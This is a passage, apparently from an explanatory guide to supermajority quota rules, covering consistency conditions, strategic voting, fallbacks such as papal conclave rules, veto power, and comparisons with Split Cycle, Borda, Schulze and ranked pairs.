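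Lowering the combination's quota to four would let the group accept "both p and q" with four votes while rejecting p, which still needs seven. That would be inconsistent, because "both p and q" implies p. To avoid this, the combination's quota must be at least seven, but it must also be at most four so that the group accepts the combination whenever it accepts p and q separately. The only way to satisfy both conditions is to require unanimity for p, for q and for the combination.

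With a single quota for all statements, deductive closure requires unanimity whenever some minimal inconsistent set has three or more statements. Separate quotas are a little more flexible. The trustees could require ten votes to affirm p, q or their combination, but only seven to affirm the opposite of any of them. Their decisions would always be consistent and deductively closed, but a project with nine votes in favour would remain undecided.

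### Do not treat a missed threshold as a "no"

A group's judgments are complete if, for each statement, the group accepts either the statement or its opposite. For a quota rule to guarantee this, the quotas for a statement and its opposite must add up to at most n + 1, where n is the number of voters. If ten trustees use a quota of seven for both, the quotas add up to 14, which is above the limit of 11, so a vote of six to four or five to five leaves the statement undecided.

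When statements are linked, the minutes should record a statement that misses its quota as "undecided", not as rejected. If a missed quota counts as a rejection, then with ten voters and a quota of seven, any four voters can commit the group to the opposite of a statement. In the trustees' vote, "both p and q" would fail, so the group would affirm p, affirm q and deny that it should fund both, a contradiction that the quota of seven had prevented.

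The table sets out Dietrich and List's conditions, first for quotas that may differ and then for a single quota:

| Requirement | Quotas that may differ | A single quota |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The quotas for a statement and its opposite add up to at most n + 1 | At most (n + 1)/2 |
| Consistency | Permitted dissenters add up to fewer than n in every minimal inconsistent set | More than n(k − 1)/k |
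| Deductive closure | A conclusion's quota is at most n minus the permitted dissenters for its premises | Unanimity, unless k is 2 |

If k is two and the number of voters is odd, simple majority meets all three requirements. If k is three or more, no single quota is both complete and consistent, because completeness requires a quota of at most slightly more than half of the votes, and consistency requires one above two-thirds.

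Separate quotas can sometimes satisfy all the requirements, but the rule may be unattractive. For the trustees' agenda, Nehring and Puppe find only one such rule that treats voters equally. Under it, the group affirms that it should fund a project, or both projects, only if everyone agrees. Otherwise it affirms the opposite. One trustee could then commit the charity to the view that it should not fund the clinic, even if the other nine want to fund it.

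Dietrich and List describe a government that must accept or reject three statements: a country has weapons of mass destruction, action should be taken against it, and if it has the weapons, action should be taken. The only quotas that guarantee complete and consistent judgments require a unanimous vote to conclude that the country has the weapons, but a single vote to conclude that action should be taken. They call this "a questionable aggregation rule". If the third statement instead says that action should be taken if *and only if* the country has the weapons, no quotas guarantee complete and consistent judgments.

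Nehring and Puppe explain these differences by tracing how a decision on one statement forces a decision on another. Once the trustees have accepted q, accepting p forces them to accept "both". Once they have accepted "not both", accepting p forces them to reject q. On the trustees' agenda, chains of such links can lead from a "yes" to a "no" but never from a "no" to a "yes", which is why one equal rule survives. When the statements compare three or more options, chains lead from every statement to every other. Only a dictatorship can then be complete and consistent, respect unanimity, decide each statement separately and never penalise extra support, which is a version of Arrow's theorem.

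### Count abstentions as missing support

Voters may also leave statements undecided. Terzopoulou (2020), in *Quota Rules for Incomplete Judgments*, gives the example of a college board that is considering whether to offer fresh fruit on campus. Only two farms can supply it:

| Share of the board | Contract with farm A | Contract with farm B | Fruit on campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Abstain | No | Abstain |
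| 20% | No | Yes | Yes |

If the board counts only votes cast, it unanimously rejects farm A, rejects farm B by four to one, and unanimously decides to offer fruit it has no way to buy. Each decision has well over two-thirds of the votes cast. If the quota is two-thirds of the whole board, only the rejection of farm B passes, which removes the contradiction.

As with rankings, the consistency formula still holds when some voters skip statements, as long as the quota is a share of all voters. Each abstention then counts toward the number of dissents the quota permits.

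Terzopoulou notes that the United Nations Security Council requires nine votes from its fifteen members on procedural matters, however many abstain, whereas Swiss referendums count only the votes cast. An organisation that adopts a two-thirds rule for linked clauses should require two-thirds of all members, as the Security Council's method would, and should expect abstentions to leave more clauses undecided.

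### Voting on statements in sequence

Groups can also avoid contradictions by taking statements one at a time and letting earlier decisions bind later ones. If earlier decisions imply a verdict on the next statement, the group adopts that verdict. Otherwise, it votes. Dietrich and List note that many real groups work this way, because earlier decisions are legally binding, serve as precedents or would cost too much to reverse.

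A sequential rule is always consistent, but the order of the votes can determine the outcome. Suppose that three ministers hold these views and decide by simple majority:

| | The country has the weapons | Act if and only if it has them | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Minister 3 | No | Yes | No |

If the government starts with the weapons, it concludes that the country has none. It then agrees that action is right only if the country has them, so it decides not to act. If it starts with the action, it decides to act, accepts the same principle and infers that the country has the weapons, although two of the three ministers believe it doesn't. Whoever sets the agenda can choose between these results.

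Ministers can also manipulate the vote. Suppose the government starts with the statement about weapons, and Minister 2 cares most about taking action. Minister 2 can pretend to believe that the country has the weapons and to accept the principle. Both statements then pass, and the government has to act.

Dietrich and List prove that if a quota is high enough for consistency, the group never accepts a statement under one voting order and its opposite under another. The order can still determine whether the group reaches a decision. If the ten trustees vote on p and q first, each passes with seven votes, and "both p and q" follows without a vote, although only four trustees support it. If they vote on the combination first, it falls short of the quota and stays undecided. With a single quota and k of three or more, only requiring unanimity makes the order irrelevant.

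Strategic voting also remains possible. Suppose the trustees vote on p and q first. One of the three who want to fund only the clinic can vote against p, which reduces p's support to six and stops the group from inferring that it should fund both projects. The group then no longer decides in favour of the clinic, but a trustee who strongly opposes funding both may accept that.

Dietrich and List prove that, apart from a technical condition on how the quotas are written, a complete or deductively closed sequential rule is safe from strategic voting exactly when the order doesn't matter. They state as a corollary that a consistent quota is enough to make such a rule safe. The trustees are a counterexample. Their quota of seven is consistent, and voting on p, q, "both", "not both", "not p" and "not q" in that order always gives deductively closed decisions, but the trustee can still gain by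 lying.

If a group has to vote in sequence, it should fix the order before anyone knows the likely results. Voting on questions of fact before questions of action at least prevents the group from inferring facts from what it wants to do.

### When voters trade support

If a group votes on all the statements at once, a single voter has little reason to lie, because each verdict depends only on the votes for that statement and extra support never hurts it. Dietrich and List show that voting honestly is then best for anyone who prefers results closer to their own judgments, but groups of voters can still make deals.

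Suppose that ten trustees vote on three unrelated proposals, A, B and C, with a quota of seven. Each proposal has four supporters among seven of the trustees. The other three trustees are divided as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee 1 | For | For | Against |
| Trustee 2 | Against | For | For |
| Trustee 3 | For | Against | For |
| **Total votes in favour** | **6** | **6** | **6** |

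If everyone votes honestly, all three proposals fail by one vote. If these three trustees agree to support everything, all three pass. Each of them wants two of the proposals and opposes the third, so the result now matches their views on two proposals instead of one.

*Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, Novaro and Endriss, 2016) studies voters who want the result to match their own judgments on as many statements as possible. It finds that when all statements have the same quota, two voters can never both gain by lying. They do best by voting honestly on any statement they agree on, and where they disagree, any change in the verdict helps one exactly as much as it hurts the other. Groups of three or more can manipulate any such quota rule, except trivial ones that accept everything or reject everything.

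These deals are fragile, because each member gains by breaking them. If Trustee 1 votes against C, A and B still pass and C fails, which is what Trustee 1 wants. If all three do the same, every proposal fails. Botan and colleagues show that quota rules become immune to group manipulation again if members fear that others will opt out. A secret ballot probably strengthens this fear, since nobody can check whether the others kept their word.

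### How large a coalition can a quota resist?

The three trustees could make their deal only because they knew that each proposal was one vote short. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* studies lies that require no information about how outsiders will vote. The members of a coalition know one another's preferences and compare the outcomes that remain possible if they vote honestly with those that remain possible if they lie. The lie is an obvious group manipulation if at least one of these conditions holds:

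- Honest voting could lead to an outcome that every member likes less than anything the lie could lead to.
- The lie could lead to an outcome that every member likes more than anything honest voting could lead to.

The quota results apply to lists of two or more items. The group accepts each item that reaches its quota and rejects the rest. Voters may rank the possible combinations of items in any way.

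Suppose ten trustees vote on building a clinic and on hiring staff for it, with a quota of seven for each. Four of them want both, but think a clinic without staff would be the worst result. If they vote honestly, the other six might add enough votes to approve the building but not the staff. If the four vote against the building, it can get at most six votes, which rules out an empty clinic. This lie is an obvious group manipulation, because the four prefer every outcome that is still possible to an empty clinic. Under a simple majority quota of six, the other six trustees could approve the building by themselves, so the four could not rule out an empty clinic by lying.

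A coalition needs as many members as the quota to force an item in, and n minus the quota, plus one, to keep it out. If it is too small to do either, every combination of items remains possible however its members vote, so it has no obvious manipulation. The largest coalition size that a quota is sure to resist is therefore the smaller of two numbers: the quota minus one, and n minus the quota. For 99 voters, this gives:

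| Rule | Quota | Largest coalition size resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 50 | 49 |
| At least two-thirds | 66 | 33 |
| More than two-thirds | 67 | 32 |
| At least nine-tenths | 90 | 9 |
| Unanimity | 99 | 0 |

In general, "at least two-thirds" resists coalitions of up to n/3 voters, rounded down. "More than two-thirds" resists one voter fewer when n is a multiple of three. Simple majority resists every coalition of fewer than half the voters, which is the most any quota can resist. Higher quotas are less resistant because they make it easier for a small group to keep items out.

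When items have no logical links, simple majority also avoids contradictions, so neither consistency nor resistance to coalitions is a reason to prefer two-thirds. A group may still want a higher quota for a decision that would be hard to reverse. If it sets different quotas for different items, the whole list resists coalitions only as well as its least resistant item. Requiring unanimity for one item reduces the protected size to zero, because a single voter can then keep that item out.

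## Decide what happens when no proposal reaches the threshold

A high quota leaves many pairs unsettled, so the group also needs a rule for what happens next. Suppose 100 voters use a quota of 67. Sixty of them rank the options abc and forty rank them bca. Everyone prefers b to c, so b beats c. Option a leads each of the others by 60 votes to 40, which is not enough, so a and b are both unbeaten. The outcome now depends on the fallback:

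| Fallback | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the status quo, which is a | a |
| Keep the status quo, which is b | b |
| Keep the status quo, which is c, unless another option beats it | b |
| Hold a simple majority vote between the unbeaten options | a |
| Choose the unbeaten option with the best average position on the ballots | b |

The group could also keep voting until enough people change their minds, or hand the matter to another body. The same ballots and quota can lead to different outcomes depending on the fallback, so the fallback deserves as much thought as the threshold.

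### What a quota gives up compared with simple majority

Kenneth May's 1952 theorem is the standard argument for using simple majority to decide between two options. If a rule treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and never penalizes an option for gaining support, it must be a quota rule. The full theorem adds positive responsiveness, which means that a single switched vote breaks a tie. Only simple majority meets all these conditions.

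A higher quota has to give something up, and the group can choose what. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, distinguish two versions of a supermajority rule. In the asymmetrical version, one option is the default and wins unless the other reaches the quota. In the symmetrical version, neither option wins without reaching the quota, and the vote may end with no verdict. With 100 voters, the possibilities are:

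| Rule | Treats both options alike | Gives a verdict whenever one option leads | Lets 34 voters block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Yes | Yes | No |
| 67 votes for change, otherwise the status quo | No | Yes | Only change |
| 67 votes for either option | Yes | No | Either option |

No rule can have "yes" in all three columns. Suppose any 34 of the 100 voters can block x, and 66 vote for x and 34 for y. Option x can't win, and the rule must give a verdict, so y wins. Now suppose everyone switches sides. Equal treatment of the options requires x to win with 34 votes, but the 66 people who now oppose x can block it.

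The symmetrical rule also responds less to changes of mind. If option x has only 34 votes during a deadlock, 33 people would have to switch to it before it won.

Goodin and List accept the asymmetrical rule where there is a good reason to favour one side. Criminal courts presume innocence, for example, so it should be harder to convict than to acquit. Without such a reason, a simple majority is enough unless a minority needs a veto. If one does, Goodin and List recommend the symmetrical rule, because favouring an option without a reason is arbitrary. The European Union sometimes has no natural default, because existing policy differs between member states.

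They make a similar case for votes on questions of fact. Suppose a regulator is judging a drug that treats a mild complaint and has only mild side effects. The regulator could approve the drug if 90 per cent certain that it works, ban it if 90 per cent certain that it does more harm than good, and otherwise allow its sale without official approval. Approval and a ban would then have to meet the same standard of proof.

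This argument supports a minimum lead in votes, though, and not a fixed share such as two-thirds. Suppose that each voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one-half, and that voters judge independently. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a group that wants to be more than c certain needs a lead of at least the smallest whole number above

log(1/c − 1) / log(1/p − 1).

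With p at 60 per cent and c at 95 per cent, the lead must be eight votes. That is nine to one in a group of ten, but only 504 to 496 in a group of 1,000. Voters often rely on the same information, so a lead of eight among 1,000 is much weaker evidence than the formula implies. Even so, anyone who defends a two-thirds rule as a standard of proof should explain why the required lead should grow in proportion to the group.

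### Keep the status quo

Keeping the status quo is the most common fallback and the easiest to administer. The political scientist Douglas Rae argued in 1975 that postponing a decision is itself an outcome, even though keeping the status quo can look neutral. He challenged readers to find a way of postponing a decision on the legality of abortion that they could explain to a pregnant woman.

Some groups can gain when no one reaches the threshold, as happened in Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary elections. Candidates needed the support of more than half of all registered voters in their constituency, and low turnout left many seats empty. According to Goodin and List, the Communist Party and the old Soviet elite benefited because other seats went unfilled.

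A group should therefore write down what will happen if every proposal fails, and who will be worse off, before choosing the status quo as the default. It should also check that the status quo will still be possible. For example, if a lease expires in June, the group can't rely on "no change" in July.

### Vote again

The Catholic Church has required a two-thirds majority to elect a pope since 1179. If no candidate reaches it, the cardinals keep voting until one does. Ponsatí and Zápal (2026), in *Electing the pope*, examine whether this threshold suits repeated voting. They call a candidate electable if enough voters to meet the quota prefer him to permanent deadlock, and stable if no rival can reach the quota against him. A higher quota makes more candidates stable but fewer electable.

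Ponsatí and Zápal prove that when there are three candidates and voters are somewhat willing to compromise, two-thirds is the only threshold that guarantees a candidate who is both. To see why, suppose that each of 100 cardinals would accept his top two candidates out of three:

- **A quota of 68 is too high.** The cardinals give 200 acceptances in total, which may divide 67, 67 and 66, so that nobody is electable.
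- **A quota of 66 is too low.** It allows the earlier 100-voter cycle, in which every candidate loses to another.
- **A quota of 67 works.** At least one candidate must have 67 acceptances. At least 34 cardinals rank any unelectable candidate last, so he cannot get 67 votes against anyone. Only electable candidates can beat each other, and they cannot form a cycle at this quota, so one of them is unbeaten.

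With 99 cardinals, the quota must still be 67 to prevent a cycle, but each candidate may have only 66 acceptances. Some candidate is then guaranteed to reach the quota only if at least one cardinal accepts all three.

In 1996, John Paul II decided that after about 30 failed ballots, more than half of the cardinals could waive the two-thirds requirement for electing a pope. A commentary in the National Catholic Reporter objected that a majority no longer needed to compromise, because it could hold firm for 10 to 12 days and then elect its candidate. The minority would probably give in long before then, so the fallback could affect the result without being used. Cardinals who took part in the 2005 conclave told the newspaper's reporter that they knew a candidate who came close to a majority would be hard to stop.

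In 2007, Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds requirement and added a rule that a long deadlock leads to a run-off between the two leading candidates. According to the same commentary, if neither can reach two-thirds, the cardinals can no longer compromise on a third candidate.

Lowering the threshold does not guarantee a quick result either. Italy's parliament elects the president by two-thirds on the first three ballots and by simple majority after that, but it needed 23 ballots in 1971 and 16 in 1992. The US Democratic Party, which then required two-thirds to nominate a presidential candidate, took 103 ballots in 1924. It chose John W. Davis as a compromise after two stronger candidates had blocked each other.

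### How delay changes who wins

Repeated voting favours people who are willing to wait. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, models a committee that chooses between two options and votes until one of them reaches the quota. Delay is costly to everyone, and people with stronger preferences hold out longer. Suppose nine members have these preferences:

| | Strength of each member's preference | Total |
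|---|---|---|
| Five members prefer A | 10, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 16 |
| Four members prefer B | 6, 6, 5, 5 | 22 |

Option A wins under simple majority. With a quota of six, any four members can block a decision, so each side needs at least four people to hold out. The fourth most determined supporter of A has a strength of only 1, while the fourth most determined supporter of B has a strength of 5. A's blocking group would therefore give up first in a long contest. Everyone can foresee this, so the committee chooses B on the first ballot.

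Quotas of seven and eight also produce B. But under unanimity, any one member can block, and A's keenest supporter can hold out longer than anyone on the other side, so A wins. In this example, only the quotas between simple majority and unanimity select the option with the greater total strength of support.

Kwiek finds a similar pattern in large committees. If preferences are spread evenly from strong support for A to strong support for B, the best threshold is exactly two-thirds. If most people hardly care and a few care a great deal, the best threshold is higher. Simple majority is best only when everyone cares to about the same degree.

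These results assume that members know how strongly everyone else feels, which is why nobody in the model wastes time. When preferences are private, members learn who cares most through delay, which may cancel the benefit of a better choice. Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos (2016), in *An experimental study of voting with costly delay*, tested three-person committees with private preferences. Repeated voting still did better than simple majority when members differed in how strongly they were likely to feel.

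Their later experiment, *Voting as a war of attrition* (Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos, 2019), was less encouraging. Participants who received feedback but could not communicate made worse choices and had higher waiting costs than those who received no feedback. Communication restored the overall benefit. Public messages limited the cost of delay but did little to improve the choice, whereas messages within groups improved the choice but had at best a moderate effect on delay.

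The model also assumes that everyone considers the status quo the worst outcome. This is plausible for an empty papal throne but not for most policy disputes. If 34 of 100 voters are happy with the existing policy, they can vote against every replacement indefinitely and lose nothing, so repeated voting keeps the status quo in place.

### Pass the matter to another body

A group that doesn't want to favour any option by default can switch to a different procedure when no proposal reaches the threshold. For example, if no American presidential candidate wins a majority in the Electoral College, the House of Representatives chooses the president. Switching doesn't always end the deadlock quickly. In 1801, the House took 36 ballots over six days to elect Thomas Jefferson.

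Goodin and List propose a version for federations. They borrow from appeal courts, where the lower court's ruling stands if the higher court splits evenly. Nobody knows in advance which side this will favour, because it depends on what the lower court decided. Similarly, if neither side of a federal vote reaches the quota, each region could decide for itself. This suits matters on which regions can reasonably differ, such as school holidays, but not a shared currency or a joint defence policy.

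Their other suggestion is to let judges draw conclusions from what the required majority has already accepted. If a legislature has endorsed an aim and agreed that a measure is necessary to achieve it, the judges could treat the measure as approved. With three linked statements, a threshold above two-thirds ensures that no equally large majority rejects the conclusion, but a smaller majority still may. By this reasoning, the ten trustees in the earlier example would fund both the clinic and the school, although six of them oppose funding both.

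### Choose among the unbeaten options

A second rule can use the ballots already cast to choose among the unbeaten options, but it can bring back the problems that the quota was meant to solve. In Condorcet's example, a quota of "more than two-thirds" leaves all three options unbeaten, and a simple majority vote among them produces the original cycle.

Ranking the options by their average position on the ballots avoids the cycle but violates independence. In the example with 60 abc voters and 40 bca voters, b has a better average position than a because the 40 put a below c. If c withdraws, a does better than b, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b. Arrow's theorem applies to the quota and the fallback together, so if the fallback completes the ranking, the combined rule can respect unanimity without a dictator only by violating independence in some cases.

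A group can also keep the status quo but let people challenge it repeatedly. Okada and Sawa (2016), in *An evolutionary approach to social choice problems with q-quota rules*, model a group that votes in each period on one randomly chosen challenger. If voters never made mistakes, the group would stay with the first unbeaten option it reached. Okada and Sawa assume that each voter votes for the wrong option with the same small probability every time.

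In the example, a already has 60 of the 67 votes it needs, so replacing b with a takes seven mistakes, while replacing a with b takes 27. As mistakes become rarer, the group therefore spends almost all its time at a. Okada and Sawa prove more generally that an option that beats every other by simple majority survives in the long run, whatever the quota.

If voters make fewer mistakes when they have more to lose, the long-run outcome under unanimity is instead the option with the best average position, which is b in the example. Neither result is much help to a group that needs an answer this year, since seven simultaneous mistakes may take a very long time to happen. But both suggest that the initial default matters less if a group can revisit its decisions.

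### Who can block

With 100 equal votes and a quota of 67, it takes at least 34 voters to block a proposal, because the remaining 66 are one short of the quota. If the status quo is the default, any 34 voters who like it can keep it, but 34 who dislike it can only block proposals they like even less.

Unequal votes can give this power to one person. Suppose four stakeholders hold 100 votes between them and the quota is still 67:

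| Votes held | What the largest holder can do | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | Pass anything alone and block anything | Nothing |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | Block anything, but pass proposals only with two others | Any two can block |

The largest holder is a dictator in the first case and a vetoer in the second. With a two-thirds quota, any stakeholder with more than about a third of the votes has a veto. A higher quota lowers that share, so a threshold meant to protect small stakeholders may instead give a large one a veto.

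The International Monetary Fund is the best-known example. It gives members votes largely according to their financial stakes, and it requires 85 per cent of the total vote for certain major decisions, including changes to those stakes. The United States holds about 16.5 per cent, so the other members cannot reach the threshold without it. The United States is not a dictator, because it would need partners with about another 68.5 per cent to reach the threshold. If the threshold were 80 per cent, it could not block a decision alone, but it could still do so with a few allies.

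Weighted votes can also create an unintended veto. If one stakeholder in a group of equals acquires others' votes, as can happen with company shares, it may end up with more than a third of the votes without any change to the rules. Capping each holder's votes below the blocking share prevents this.

### The dispute over majority and supermajority rule

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic defence of high thresholds in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A collective decision can harm people who voted against it. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, but reaching it takes too much time and bargaining. They therefore consider a supermajority a reasonable compromise when the possible losses are serious. It also protects people from a narrow majority that may disappear by the next vote.

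Rae's reply, in a paper of 1969, was that blocking imposes costs too. He asked which rule gives a voter the best chance of getting the result they want, if they don't yet know which side they will be on. Suppose that each of five voters is equally likely to support or oppose any proposed change, independently of the others, and that the status quo stands if the proposal fails:

| Votes needed for change | Chance that the result matches a given voter's wish |
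|---|---|
| 3 | 68.8% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 53.1% |

In a group of five, simple majority gives the most people the result they want. Raising the quota from three to four changes the result only when exactly three people support the proposal, and it then disappoints those three to satisfy the other two.

Rae's calculation treats every disappointment as equally bad, which Buchanan and Tullock would dispute. Suppose instead that a change brings each supporter a gain of G and costs each opponent L. If a share s of the voters supports it, the total gain exceeds the total loss when

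s > L/(G + L).

If G and L are equal, the threshold should be one-half. It should be two-thirds when an unwanted change hurts an opponent twice as much as a wanted one helps a supporter. If failing to act is the greater danger, so that G is twice L, the threshold should be one-third, which lets a minority force the change. Buchanan and Tullock might object to adding up different people's gains and losses at all, because their argument rests on consent. But anyone who defends two-thirds by pointing to opponents' losses needs some reason to think those losses are about twice as large as supporters' gains.

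Defenders of majority rule also deny that high thresholds reliably protect minorities. Suppose three camps of 36, 34 and 30 people are bargaining over a budget. Under simple majority, any two camps can pass one, so the smallest camp is as useful an ally as the others. If the larger two exclude it, it can offer one of them a better deal. With a quota of 67, the larger two can still pass a budget together, with 70 votes, but the smallest camp loses all its voting power because it can't pass a budget with either of them or block one they both support.

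This argument depends on shifting majorities. If 60 people always vote together against the other 40, the minority has no one to bargain with, and simple majority lets the 60 impose whatever they like. Goodin and List consider this the best reason for giving a minority a veto. With a quota of 67, the 40 can stop any new measure against them.

However, the veto does not help the 40 if the existing rules harm them. To repeal an unjust law, they need 11 allies under simple majority and 27 under the higher quota. In the United States Senate, southern senators used the supermajority requirement for ending debate to obstruct civil rights bills. The rule protected that minority of senators rather than the Black citizens whom the bills would have helped.

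In *Counting the Many* (2013), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that supermajority rules give extra weight to those who benefit from existing arrangements, often people who already have power. She would rather slow majorities down, for instance through delay and further deliberation, and then let them decide. Defenders of high thresholds can reply that delay does little to protect a permanent minority, which will still be outvoted later.

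Whether a high threshold is better than a simple majority depends on how harmful the default is, and to whom. Suppose 34 of 100 members can block a proposal. If the proposal is to introduce surveillance and the default is to have none, the high threshold protects the people who would be watched. If the surveillance is already under way and continues by default, the same threshold makes it harder for the people being watched to end it. A group that doesn't know which situation it will face has less reason to depart from a simple majority.

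The effects of a default can also change over time. A high threshold protects a law's wording, but new technology may change what the law does in practice. A privacy law written for paper files may offer little protection against a searchable database, and a blocking minority can keep that law in place. One remedy is to give important rules an expiry date, after which the group has to decide again. This works only if the group also decides what happens if no replacement reaches the quota.

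### Whether the threshold can change itself

If 51 of 100 members can change the threshold, they can lower it to 51 and then pass whatever they like. A two-thirds requirement therefore constrains a determined majority only if changing it also takes at least two-thirds. This leaves open whether the members would vote to keep the two-thirds requirement.

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* studies self-maintaining rules, under which no motion to replace the rule can pass. In its model, voters judge each rule as Rae did, by how often they expect the result to match their wishes. If the five voters above had a quota of four, switching to simple majority would raise everyone's chance of getting their way from 62.5 to 68.8 per cent, so all five would vote for the switch and it would pass. Barberà and Jackson found in 2004 that simple majority is the only stable rule among those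 that give everyone an equal vote and also govern their own replacement.

That result is reassuring only if votes must stay equal. Otherwise, three of the five could use their simple majority to restrict voting to themselves. Each of the three would then get their way 75 per cent of the time, while the other two would get theirs only half the time, by chance. To prevent this, a constitution needs a separate guarantee of equal votes that a simple majority can't remove.

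Without such a guarantee, very few rules survive under every belief voters might hold about future decisions, even if indifferent people always vote to keep the existing rule. The paper shows that, among rules in which extra support never hurts and unanimous votes prevail, the only survivors are dictatorship, majority voting among three people, and rules that require the support of one person with a veto and at least one of certain partners. An "at least two-thirds" rule survives only when there are exactly three voters, since it then means two out of three. If indifferent people may vote for change, and everyone expects each future vote to be an independent coin toss, only dictatorship survives.

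A two-thirds rule can still last if a large enough minority expects to need its veto, because that minority can also veto a change to the rule. Suppose all five voters expect future proposals to set voters 1, 2 and 3 against voters 4 and 5. The first three would like to replace the quota of four, but the other two can block the change, just as they expect to block the proposals.

Many constitutions make amendments harder to pass than ordinary decisions. According to the paper, this may not be enough to protect them, because whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers under the ordinary rule may be able to ignore the amendment rule. Even requiring unanimity for amendments may not preserve a high quota. Suppose that 100 voters use a quota of 67, and everyone expects each future proposal to have exactly 60 supporters, with everyone equally likely to be among them. Under the existing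 quota, every proposal would fail, and each voter would expect to get their way 40 per cent of the time. With a quota of 60, every proposal would pass, and each would expect to get their way 60 per cent of the time, so all 100 would vote for the lower quota.

More rules survive if voters look further ahead. A group may hesitate to make a change that benefits it now if the new rule would then let others make a second change that harms it. The paper checked all 1,683 weighted voting rules for five people, under the coin-toss assumption, and found that far-sighted voters would keep some fairer rules that short-sighted voters would abandon.

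How much voters gain or lose also matters, but these voters consider only how often they get their way. Suppose instead that each supporter gains one unit from a change and each opponent loses two. With a quota of 60, each of the 100 voters would have a 60 per cent chance of gaining one unit and a 40 per cent chance of losing two, an average loss of 0.2 units per proposal. They would all then vote to keep the quota at 67.

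## Compare the quota with rules that resolve cycles in other ways

A quota high enough to exclude cycles also ignores some clear majorities. *Consistent Linear Orders for Supermajority Rules* (Okumura, 2023) describes a group in which 60 per cent of voters prefer each of a, b and c to d, while 70 per cent prefer a to b, 66 per cent prefer b to c, and 64 per cent prefer c to a. A quota that rules out cycles among four options must be more than three-quarters, so it settles none of these pairs. Option d is therefore unbeaten under the quota, although it loses to every other option by 60 to 40. Other rules can exclude d because they give up independence, which lets their ranking of two options depend on how voters rank the rest.

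### Split Cycle discards the weakest victory in each cycle

Suppose 100 voters submit these rankings:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 33 | abcd |
| 28 | bcda |
| 20 | cdab |
| 19 | dabc |

At a two-thirds quota of 67, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, so every option is beaten. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* recommends Split Cycle, a rule that starts from simple majorities and removes the cycles in three steps.

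The six majority victories are c over d (81 votes), b over c (80), a over b (72), d over a (67), b over d (61) and a over c (52).

**Find the weakest victory in each cycle.** These victories form three cycles:

| Cycle | Weakest victory |
|---|---|
| a over b, b over c, c over d, d over a | d over a, with 67 votes |
| a over b, b over d, d over a | b over d, with 61 votes |
| a over c, c over d, d over a | a over c, with 52 votes |

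Discarding those victories leaves the group with a over b, b over c and c over d, so a wins. The 67 people who prefer d to a may object, but each remaining victory has more support, with 72 people preferring a to b, 80 preferring b to c and 81 preferring c to d.

At least one option is always unbeaten under Split Cycle. If every option lost to another, the remaining victories would contain a cycle, which is impossible because Split Cycle removes the weakest victory from every cycle. If several options are unbeaten, the group needs a tiebreak.

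The safe quota for these voters is 76. It accepts only b over c and c over d, so a and b are both unbeaten. When ballots contain no ties, Split Cycle keeps every victory that a safe quota accepts. Those victories can't form a cycle by themselves, so the weakest victory in any cycle falls below the quota. Split Cycle's winners are therefore always among the options that the safe quota leaves unbeaten, and are often fewer.

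This is a strong argument against a high quota if the group only wants to avoid cycles. It is weaker if the group also wants to protect a minority, because Split Cycle ranks one option above another on a vote of 51 to 49 when the two don't belong to a cycle.

### The Borda count adds up positions

Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving each option points for its position on every ballot. With four options, a first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place none. On the same ballots, b wins:

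| Option | Points |
|---|---|
| b | 169 |
| a | 157 |
| c | 149 |
| d | 125 |

An option's score is the total number of votes it gets in its comparisons with the others. Option b gets 28 votes against a, 80 against c and 61 against d. It wins because its large victories over c and d make up for its loss to a, even though 72 of the 100 voters prefer a to b.

A wide gap between two options on a ballot may be tactical, although supporters of the Borda count regard it as evidence of a strong preference. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* gives an example with four voters and five options. One voter ranks x first and y last, while the other three rank y immediately above x. Option x gains four points on y from the first ballot and loses one on each of the others, so it finishes ahead of y even though three of the four voters prefer y. The first voter may have ranked the other three options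 above y just to achieve this.

### Complete rankings that fit every quota

Okumura's method avoids having to choose a quota. It considers every quota above one-half and looks for rankings that contradict none of the results. If the comparisons at some quota form a cycle, the method treats the options in that cycle as tied. For the 100 voters, this gives:

| Quota | Comparisons accepted | Required order |
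|---|---|---|
| 82 or more | None | Any |
| 81 | c over d | c above d |
| 73 to 80 | b over c, c over d | b above c above d |
| 68 to 72 | a over b, b over c, c over d | abcd |
| 51 to 67 | The same three, d over a, and possibly others | Any, since all four are tied |

Only abcd fits every row. Okumura proves that at least one ranking fits, whatever the ballots. In the example at the start of this section, abcd is again the only ranking that fits, so d comes last. A single quota would not produce this ranking. A quota below 60 per cent would put d last but leave a, b and c tied, while one above 64 per cent would remove the cycle but allow d to come first.

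These are exactly the rankings that the Schulze method can produce. The method compares chains of majority victories and scores each chain by its weakest victory. The strongest chain from a to d runs through b and c, and its weakest victory has 72 votes. The strongest chain from d to a is the direct victory, with 67 votes, so the Schulze method ranks a above d.

Ranked pairs, a method Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, accepts victories from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts c over d, b over c and a over b, then skips d over a. It also accepts b over d and a over c, which again gives abcd.

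To connect the two methods, Okumura uses a second procedure that creates fewer ties. At each quota, it turns a victory into a tie only if a chain of other victories leads from the loser back to the winner. A victory survives at some quota exactly when it is larger than the smallest victory in every such chain. Split Cycle keeps a victory under the same condition, so the rankings that fit the procedure's results are those that respect every victory Split Cycle keeps. These include every ranking that either method produces.

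Completing the ranking can mean that the order of two options reverses when voters move only a third. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method both put a above d, although 67 voters prefer d. If every voter moved c to the bottom of their ballot, both methods would put d above a, even though no voter had changed their preference between the two. Split Cycle leaves a and d unsettled on the original ballots and puts d above a on the new ones, so its result changes but never reverses.

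### Let the required support vary with the ballots

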